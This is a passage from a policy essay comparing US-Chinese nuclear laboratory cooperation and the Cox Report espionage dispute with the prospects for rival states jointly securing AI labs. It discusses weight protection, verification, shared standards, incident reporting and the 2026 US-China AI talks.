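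Trust probably doesn't explain the 1990 visit, which took place a year after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. Hopkins thought his hosts wanted to deter the United States by having the visitors report at home that China was a competent adversary. Foreigners could no longer easily follow China's progress themselves, because it had moved its tests underground after 1980. If the Americans failed to ask the right questions, the Chinese gave them hints.

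Wu's account of Chinese strategy fits this explanation. He writes that China has to hide the number and location of its weapons, because an enemy could use that information to destroy its small arsenal in a first strike. A tour of a test tunnel did not reveal the number or location of the weapons.

The Americans knew less about some of their own guests. In 1989 Stillman looked after five Chinese visitors to a physics conference in Albuquerque. They seemed to be cheerful academic tourists, but Reed writes in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* that within a year or two all five turned out to be top weapons scientists.

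### What the laboratories shared

In February 1994 Yang brought five people connected with the weapons program to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They included General Qian Shaojun and Hu Side, who soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The Chinese asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the 1990 visit to Lop Nur, but DOE refused.

Hecker went to China twice that year. In March he found that safety and security practices at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian center in Beijing, were lax or nonexistent. In October he visited the Academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan. His hosts were candid, even about Tiananmen. He did not know that the Academy was testing a new warhead design at Lop Nur during his visit.

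He wanted to start with joint physics, as Los Alamos had done at Sarov, and move on to security once the scientists knew each other. The State Department limited the exchange to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique published by Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), says that officials from several departments and the White House approved every topic. Counterintelligence officers oversaw the work, and the US embassy in Beijing had to approve each activity. Only two people at each of the three American laboratories ran the program.

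One of the main reasons the Americans demanded access in Russia was to audit their spending. That reason did not apply in China, where each country paid its own costs. But Hecker complains that the official controls ended the laboratories' close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

The two sides shared basic methods for protecting a site and keeping track of its nuclear material. In June 1998 they held a week-long demonstration at the Beijing institute to show Chinese officials and the nuclear industry how the methods work together. They also wrote a primer in both languages and held workshops on export controls and on monitoring arms treaties. By the end of the year they were planning to try one of the methods at a Chinese fuel plant.

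### The request for coded locks

During Agnew's visit to Lop Nur, his Chinese hosts had also made a more sensitive request, for help with permissive action links, the coded locks on warheads. Agnew took the request to Washington, where DOE officials told him that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. He thought this was very shortsighted.

The legal objection was weaker for China than for Pakistan, because China tested its first bomb before 1967 and the treaty therefore recognizes it as a nuclear-weapon state. According to Ding, Americans also feared that sharing the locks might teach China how to defeat the ones on American weapons. China could have used that knowledge only if it got hold of an American weapon, which was unlikely but is the situation the locks are designed for.

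Refusing also had a downside. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told DOE that China seemed to rely on strict procedures to keep its warheads safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. The same paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with locks, in which case the American refusal had not kept the technology from China.

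### What the Cox Report alleged

Representative Christopher Cox's committee began work in June 1998 by investigating American companies that had launched satellites on Chinese rockets. In October it extended the investigation to the weapons laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had given the CIA a classified Chinese document with details of the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead. The White House released some of the committee's conclusions in January 1999, and a declassified version of the report followed in May.

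The table sets the main nuclear allegations beside the answers that Johnston and colleagues gave.

| Allegation | Answer |
|---|---|
| China stole design information on every thermonuclear warhead on American ballistic missiles, and on the neutron bomb | The only evidence offered was an informant with some data on one system |
| The stolen secrets gave China design information on a par with the United States | No evidence traced Chinese weapons to American designs, and new ones would need nuclear tests |
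| The exchanges between laboratories were a pipeline for secrets | Officials controlled the exchange from the start, and no discussion came close to useful weapons information |
| Security at the laboratories fell below even minimal standards | The committee did not define the standards or compare the laboratories with anyone else |

The critics had a stake in the matter, because a Livermore physicist responsible for Chinese affairs wrote the chapter on the exchange and the editor was a former director of that laboratory. The critics acknowledged that some of the committee's evidence might still be classified.

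A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the head of US intelligence, gave a better assessment. It concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons development. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It could not determine how much China had learned from spying and how much from scientific contacts, publications, leaks to the press or its own research.

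So the espionage was real, but there is no public evidence that it happened through the exchange. The timing is evidence against it, because the informant produced the W-88 document in 1995 and the exchange held its first workshops in 1996. The information could have leaked during an earlier visit, since Chinese weapons scientists had been coming to Los Alamos since the 1980s, but it could also have come from someone who never met a Chinese visitor.

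Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. The government fired him in March 1999, and prosecutors later charged him with moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer. They never charged him with espionage, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker calls Lee's security violations "egregious", but says nobody has ever proved the claims of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

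### How both countries closed their laboratories

China cut back contact first. In February 1999 its agencies told the Americans that new technical work on verifying the nuclear test ban would have to wait for a better time. They postponed visits in both directions and pulled out of an arms control meeting at an American laboratory. Over the following months they canceled other activities. Congress and American government agencies also strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese.

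Congress suspended laboratory visits from sensitive countries because of an accusation against China, but the suspension also covered Russia and restricted the Russian scientists who were working with DOE to protect plutonium. By December 1999, Johnston and colleagues reported that the new security measures had harmed the work with former Soviet scientists. In September 1999, Congress also voted to put the weapons laboratories under the National Nuclear Security Administration, a new, partly independent agency within DOE.

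The Stanford critics wanted strict protection for the few secrets that mattered, instead of loose restrictions on a mass of mostly public information. They argued that isolating the laboratories would make it harder to hire good scientists. The Jeremiah panel had also seen value in the contacts with China and Russia, including for weapons safety, and had urged a separate study of their benefits and drawbacks.

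### Two conditions for starting again

In January 2004, Hu Side told Hecker in Beijing that he wanted to resume the cooperation. Linton Brooks, who ran the new nuclear agency, had already written to General Qian to say that DOE was willing. Qian wanted a letter that also said the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries.

Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal, but not to say that the United States had benefited, because officials still believed what the Cox Report had implied. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, Brooks told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it.

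Hu explained why Qian would not give way. The Chinese public had known little about the weapons program until the Cox Report's accusations spread through the Chinese media, and people generally believed them. The scientists who had built China's bombs found that even their friends and relatives thought they had stolen the designs. The accusations had humiliated the people whose approval the United States needed to restart the exchange.

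The two sides also wanted different things. Hu said that only about 100 of the Academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material or on related tasks. The Academy was more interested in basic science, which would help it maintain its warheads without testing. It therefore had little use for the work on nuclear material that Washington considered safe, and wanted to cooperate on the subject most likely to alarm Congress.

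DOE turned to China's civilian nuclear agencies instead. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material. They later set up a nuclear security training center in Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker says he does not know how much of this work reached the weapons sites, but later says he believes it greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. His first statement is easier to support, because American specialists had lost direct contact with the weapons sites in 1999.

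China kept working with Russia's weapons laboratories. Russian specialists from Snezhinsk had run experiments at Mianyang in May 1993, and in 2020 the Academy's president wrote to the Russians about their continuing cooperation. Hecker's review of Russian publications suggests that this work dealt mainly with science relevant to weapons and much less with security.

### Hecker's case against the theft explanation

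In a reassessment published in July 2026, Hecker accepts that spying helped China but argues that its weapons program rests mainly on Chinese work. He thinks China cared more about how Americans did weapons science than about the details of any one weapon. A stolen design soon goes out of date, while a country that learns to run a good laboratory can keep producing its own designs.

Hecker's evidence is what China built after the exchange ended. The Academy now has modern experimental facilities and supercomputers, and its graduate school had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. Scientists who returned from the United States brought back habits such as checking computer models against experiments. Hecker also thinks that China's small number of nuclear tests, 45 or 46 compared with 1,054 by the United States, still limits how sophisticated its warheads can be.

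This is good evidence that China has a capable program of its own, but it doesn't show how much the stolen information helped. China kept testing until July 1996, so anything it stole before then could have influenced its last tests. Hecker himself writes that no one can measure the benefit from what is publicly known.

His argument could also be used against the exchanges. If China gained most from seeing how American laboratories worked, a visitor could have learned something valuable without seeing classified material. The Washington Times (2023) reports that critics blame both espionage and the laboratory exchanges for China's progress. It cites Strider, a private intelligence firm, which found that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos went to China between 1987 and 2021 to help with sensitive projects.

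Those scientists' careers are not evidence about the 1990s exchange, which was small and covered a few approved subjects. But the careers suggest that Hecker and the critics disagree more about what to call the events than about what happened. Both describe people who learned in American institutions and used that knowledge in China. In response, Hecker recommends that the United States protect the fields where it leads and rely more on staying ahead than on slowing China down.

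### Unofficial cooperation since 2014

Some of the people from the laboratory exchange later met through Stanford. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe a series of workshops from 2014 to 2020, paid for mostly by American foundations. Staff from the Academy's policy center took part. After 2013 China restricted foreign travel by its participants, so most meetings took place at Stanford's center at Peking University.

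The organizers avoided sensitive technology by studying the threats that security systems had to stop and leaving the equipment to each country. They chose this approach because they assumed China could already build any security system it wanted. In the first phase, specialists analyzed how to detect smuggled nuclear material, respond to a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material, and trace the origin of material after an incident. From 2016 they ran tabletop exercises on terrorist scenarios, with many younger participants. In 2018 and 2019 they concentrated on North Korea, including how outsiders might verify that it was dismantling its program.

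This approach revealed little about either country's own sites, but it also kept anyone from checking whether those sites were secure. The workshops stopped in early 2020 because of the pandemic.

Official relations had worsened by then. In 2018 the US government heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China, citing theft and possible military use. Pan, who favors a cautious revival of cooperation, notes that the fear of theft had some basis. According to the US Justice Department, Chinese hackers had broken into the reactor company Westinghouse while it was negotiating a legal transfer of its technology. Hecker writes that by 2026 the two countries had essentially no official military or technical cooperation on nuclear matters.

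Unofficial talks continued, and in July 2026 American and Chinese specialists held a dialogue on nuclear security. NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, describes what appears to be this meeting. The delegations discussed using AI to test defenses against more realistic threats and to track nuclear material better, especially in transit. They also worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, machine errors and staff who rely too heavily on AI. They agreed that humans must stay involved in every decision about AI inside nuclear facilities, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency should have the money and authority to govern AI's use in nuclear security.

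## What securing AI labs jointly would require rivals to show each other

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The measures they announced did not include helping to protect each other's labs. Joint hardening, in which rival states cooperate to make their AI labs harder to steal from, is still an idea in research papers, which describe it only briefly.

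Securing AI labs jointly makes most sense if both governments fear a third party, such as a criminal group or a smaller state that could copy a dangerous model and use it against either of them. But each government would also suspect its partner of wanting to steal its models. The United States had no use for Russian plutonium, so the FSB mainly had to worry about what American visitors might learn. An AI model consists entirely of information, so a spy would also want what the two sides were protecting.

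### How a lab protects model weights

The weights are computer files. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A lab needs copies in every data center that runs the model for customers, so it can't lock the files away.

Access controls limit which people and programs can read a model's files. Many researchers can send the model inputs and study its outputs without being able to copy it. For the few who need to copy it, the lab can require a second person's approval, much as nuclear sites require two people to be present when anyone opens a container.

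Encryption protects a model's weights in storage. A lab can keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without releasing it. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so they are harder to protect while in use. Some newer AI chips decrypt them in a protected area that even the data center's administrators should not be able to read.

An engineer with permission to use the files could still steal them. Labs can reduce this risk by checking staff backgrounds and monitoring what staff do. Software can log every access and raise an alarm if, say, someone starts an unusually large transfer.

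Nuclear accounting has no close equivalent at AI labs, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and nothing goes missing. Labs instead have to monitor what data leaves their systems.

Suppose a data center holds a one-terabyte model, sends its customers 40 gigabytes of text a day and lets no other data out. (These numbers are invented.) A hacker who took over all the outgoing traffic would need

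1,000 gigabytes / 40 gigabytes per day = 25 days

to send out the weights. Customers would notice long before that. A hacker who used only 1 percent of the traffic would need almost seven years. But someone who could plug a fast drive into the right machine, and get past the encryption, could copy the model at one gigabyte per second in about 17 minutes. The limit on outgoing data is therefore useful only if the lab also controls who can touch the machines.

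To confirm all this, an inspector would have to learn which cables leave the building, how much data they carry and how small a leak must be to go undetected, all of which a thief would also want to know.

### A proposal for shared standards

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) proposes a way for rivals to cooperate while revealing less to each other. Its 22 authors come from universities and research institutes, mostly in Britain and North America. The paper devotes one paragraph to protecting model weights, under the heading "Secure weight infrastructure standards".

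Each lab would keep its own security measures confidential. The countries would work together on cryptographic methods designed for very large weight files, specifications for connecting hardware security modules to AI systems, and ways for a third party to check a lab's security without access to the weights. The paper's precedents are nuclear safeguards inspections and international cryptography standards, which let countries agree on a framework while keeping their own implementations secure. According to the paper, the countries should share only high-level protocols and standards, and the work must not reveal weaknesses in existing systems.

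Cryptography suits this approach because a good encryption method stays secure even if an enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, so two rivals can publish the method and argue about it openly. The same isn't true of a guard's routine or an alarm's threshold. Shared standards would probably help more with encryption and hardware than with dishonest employees, because a lab's defenses against employees depend more on what the employees don't know.

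Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers in cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. For weight security, the last two are more serious; the first two seem minor, since protecting a model's weights better doesn't make the model more capable.

One possible harm is a hidden backdoor in a jointly designed system, which would let a country appear to comply when it was not. The paper suggests developing such systems in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. The worry has a precedent in cryptography. In 2013 the US standards agency advised against using a random number generator from an international standard, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had built a weakness into it. Open publication had helped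 outside experts raise the possibility of a backdoor in 2007, but it did not keep the generator out of use.

### What each form of cooperation would reveal

Rivals could cooperate on lab security in at least five ways. The table lists them in rough order of how much each would reveal. Bucknall and colleagues discuss versions of all five but do not rank them this way, so the order is an inference.

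| Form of cooperation | What the rival would learn | What the rival still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | What the other side considers good protection | Whether any lab follows them |
| Incident reports | That something went wrong, and perhaps how | What the other side did not report |
| Joint research on protective technology | What the other side's specialists know and can build | Whether labs use the results |
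| Checks by an outside body | Whether a lab passed, plus anything the inspectors leak | How good the lab's defenses are in detail |
| Visits to a lab or data center | Layout, equipment, staff and routines | What changes after the visit |

Forms of cooperation that require rivals to reveal more usually let them verify more. Two countries could agree on an excellent security standard, for example, without either finding out whether the other's labs had adopted it.

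Incident reports could move up or down this list depending on how detailed they are. A warning that a thief has copied a dangerous model reveals little about the lab's defenses, but a full account of how the thief got in could reveal more than years of joint research on a test system, especially if the lab has not yet fixed the problem. Bucknall and colleagues say any reporting standard would have to specify which incidents countries must report, what information they must share and who should receive it.

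Technology could replace some inspectors in outside checks. The paper mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lab could publish a short digital fingerprint of its encrypted weights and later prove that it was running the same model, without showing anyone the weights. But this would not prove that the lab had no second, unencrypted copy on another machine. A Russian videotape of a storage room had a similar limit.

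Another model is the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory and take pictures. The aircraft may carry only approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being overflown can inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. The equivalent for an AI lab might be a program that runs on the lab's own machines and reports only whether the required protections are switched on. Both sides would read the program first, but they would still have to trust the machine running it.

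Bucknall and colleagues think verification is a relatively safe subject because it usually means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a lab used, instead of discovering something new. Security is harder to check this way. An inspector can confirm that a lab has a hardware security module without learning much, but that doesn't show that the lab is secure. To find that out, someone has to look for the easiest way to steal the weights, which is what the lab needs to hide. Bucknall and colleagues themselves warn that inspectors in a data center could learn about its hardware, the hardware's vulnerabilities and its security systems.

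### RAND's case against technical cooperation

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and talk to China about risk management protocols and incident reporting, which are near the top of the table.

The main reason is that many safety techniques also make AI more useful. Developers train models on human ratings to make them behave well, but the same method could make a model follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help hackers could also help someone train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best American chips.

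The commentary sees some truth in the objection that China's researchers would discover most of these techniques anyway. But it argues that even a lead of a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

RAND does not discuss model weights, and this argument applies to them only partly, because a better way to store encryption keys would not help anyone train a stronger model. The commentary's other argument applies more directly. It compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. A government that trusted its labs' security might be more willing to build dangerous models or give them to its military.

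Another drawback, which the commentary leaves out, is that better security at a Chinese lab would keep out American spies as well as criminals. A government that relied on spying to follow its rival's progress would lose some of that information, and it might decide that the danger from third parties was not serious enough to justify the loss.

RAND sees a stronger case for cooperation on incidents. When its commentary appeared, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could have learned from China's experience. RAND also recommends getting to know Chinese specialists early, because deeper cooperation might depend on those relationships. It cites American help with coded locks for nuclear weapons, where it says earlier contact between experts helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union.

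The Soviet case supports this only weakly, because the early locks were simple enough to share with little contact between scientists. The American and Russian laboratories of the 1990s are a better example.

### A nuclear storehouse and an AI lab

Some researchers doubt that nuclear history is much use for AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and lists the usual objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one purpose. AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Experts also disagree about how dangerous it is.

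Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Several of the objections also concern who could enter an AI lab and what they could check there. The table compares nuclear sites and AI labs on the points that mattered most in the Russian access disputes. The entries for AI labs are mostly inferences, since no rival states have tried to secure AI labs jointly.

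| Question | Russian nuclear storehouse | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone inspect the protection without seeing the secret? | At the fence, but less so at the vault | On a test system, but less so on a live one |
| Can a visitor carry the secret away? | Information, but not the material | Ideas, and possibly the weights |
| Does a foreign payer need proof? | Yes | Probably not |
| Who owns the site? | The state | Mostly private companies |
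| Do the defenses stay the same long enough to check? | Often for years, with maintenance | Software can change within days |

American and Russian engineers could exchange warhead monitors and test them at research centers because the equipment worked outside the warhead. Specialists could similarly test a hardware security module without exposing secret weights, by using meaningless data or a model whose weights are already public. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so suitable models would be easy to find. But a successful test would not show how a lab had set up its own equipment, who had permission to use it or whether engineers had found a way around it.

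A visitor could not have carried a useful amount of plutonium out of a Russian vault unless the guards and radiation monitors had failed badly. A terabyte of model weights has virtually no mass and sets off no radiation alarm, but a supervised visitor without a login could not copy it by walking past the machines. The greater dangers would be that the visitor planted a device, identified employees to recruit, or learned enough to help a hacker later.

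Visitors could also learn how a lab trains its models, which securing the weights would not prevent. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who used Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project to argue that important AI ideas would leak even under wartime security. If he is right, a rival could learn how to build its own model even if the lab protected its weights perfectly. Protecting the weights would still help, because the rival would need chips and would have to pay for the training.

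Many of the disputes over access in Russia began because American officials had to show Congress what they had bought. The United States and China can both afford to protect their own labs, so neither would need to audit the other's purchases. That would remove one reason to demand entry, as separate funding did in the exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. But it would also remove a source of influence. DOE could withhold money from a Russian site with too few guards, while an American official who found a weakness in a Chinese lab could only ask the company to fix it.

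**Ownership.** Minatom could open its own buildings if the FSB agreed. An American president who promised China access to a lab would have to persuade or compel the private company that runs it, and that company might rent its data centers from someone else. The company would be letting in a commercial competitor as well as a foreign state. Private ownership could help with less sensitive work, though. According to Bucknall and colleagues, companies in both countries, including 17 in China, have signed voluntary safety commitments, and American and Chinese researchers publish together more than researchers from any other two countries. Their governments have cooperated much less.

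A rival's findings from a visit to an AI lab might be out of date within weeks, because the lab can rewrite its access rules overnight and replace its chips every few years. By contrast, when Americans returned to one Russian nuclear site after several years, they found their equipment in severe disrepair, but it was still the same equipment. Constant remote monitoring of an AI lab would keep the rival's information current, but it would also give the rival a continuous view of the lab's security and possibly of how busy its machines were.

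Fairness could also be a problem. Hatz describes work by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve America's nuclear lead, and that AI proposals with a similar effect will look unfair to rivals. A security standard might preserve the leading country's advantage even if it treated everyone alike, since the country with the best models has the most to lose from theft.

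Some strategists would want labs to stay vulnerable. Hatz summarizes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power refrains from trying to dominate through superintelligent AI because its rivals could attack the infrastructure this would require. The same strategy calls for securing model weights against rogue actors. The two aims are partly compatible, because encrypting the weights does not protect a data center from a missile or a power cut. But defenses that keep thieves out of a lab's network would also keep out rivals trying to sabotage it.

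### Official contacts in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under President Trump, the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

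This time trade negotiators led the AI talks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai explained that they already met often and had a stable way of communicating, and predicted that the talks would lean toward trade questions such as export controls. Using trade negotiators made the talks easier to start, but it also put AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs and chips.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of significant AI incidents. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) adds that they wanted greater transparency.

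Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks by the end of November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the official American statement called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement called it simply AI. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but the two sides still had to settle what the channel was for.

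Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed three subjects for the next talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their November AI talks?"). The first was a common definition of a major risk. The second was incident reporting, including which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. The third was involving more countries in AI governance. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that California could begin building trust and rules while the federal government moved more slowly.

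Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November 10 speech that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to the same outlet's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

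Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on basic safety measures, and that the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting. Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the trip to oppose global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

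On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US and China discuss next on AI?") still described the next round of talks as due that month. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the article, wanted the two countries to move on to discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

The incident channel is close to what RAND had recommended, and it would reveal relatively little. It could help lab security if the two governments counted the theft of a dangerous model as an incident. But the victim would have to admit that its defenses had failed, possibly to the government that had ordered the theft. A government that did not yet know who the thief was would have good reason to delay reporting the theft.

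### Distillation and Chinese suspicions

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not illegal in itself, but both companies' terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) describe accusations of AI theft as part of the mistrust surrounding the September talks, though the accusations did not stop the talks.

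Joint hardening would do little about this complaint, because a company can distill a model without touching its weights. It only needs to ask the model many questions, perhaps through thousands of accounts. To stop it, a lab has to work out which customers are collecting answers for training. American labs would be reluctant to explain their methods for this to Chinese specialists, because doing so would tell the accused companies how to avoid being caught.

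Some Chinese commentators distrusted America's motives for the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they and Chinese state media thought Washington had asked for a dialogue because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries and expected the United States to tighten its controls further.

American supporters of the AI talks gave Chinese officials another reason for suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials argued the dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were trying to persuade Americans that the talks were worthwhile, as Hugh Casey of Los Alamos had done for the Russian exchanges, but a Chinese counterintelligence officer could read their argument as a plan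 to collect intelligence.

Chinese officials have also worried about American hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chips, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. An American-made security module for a Chinese lab would probably raise the same fear, which is a practical reason to agree on a standard and let each country build its own equipment.
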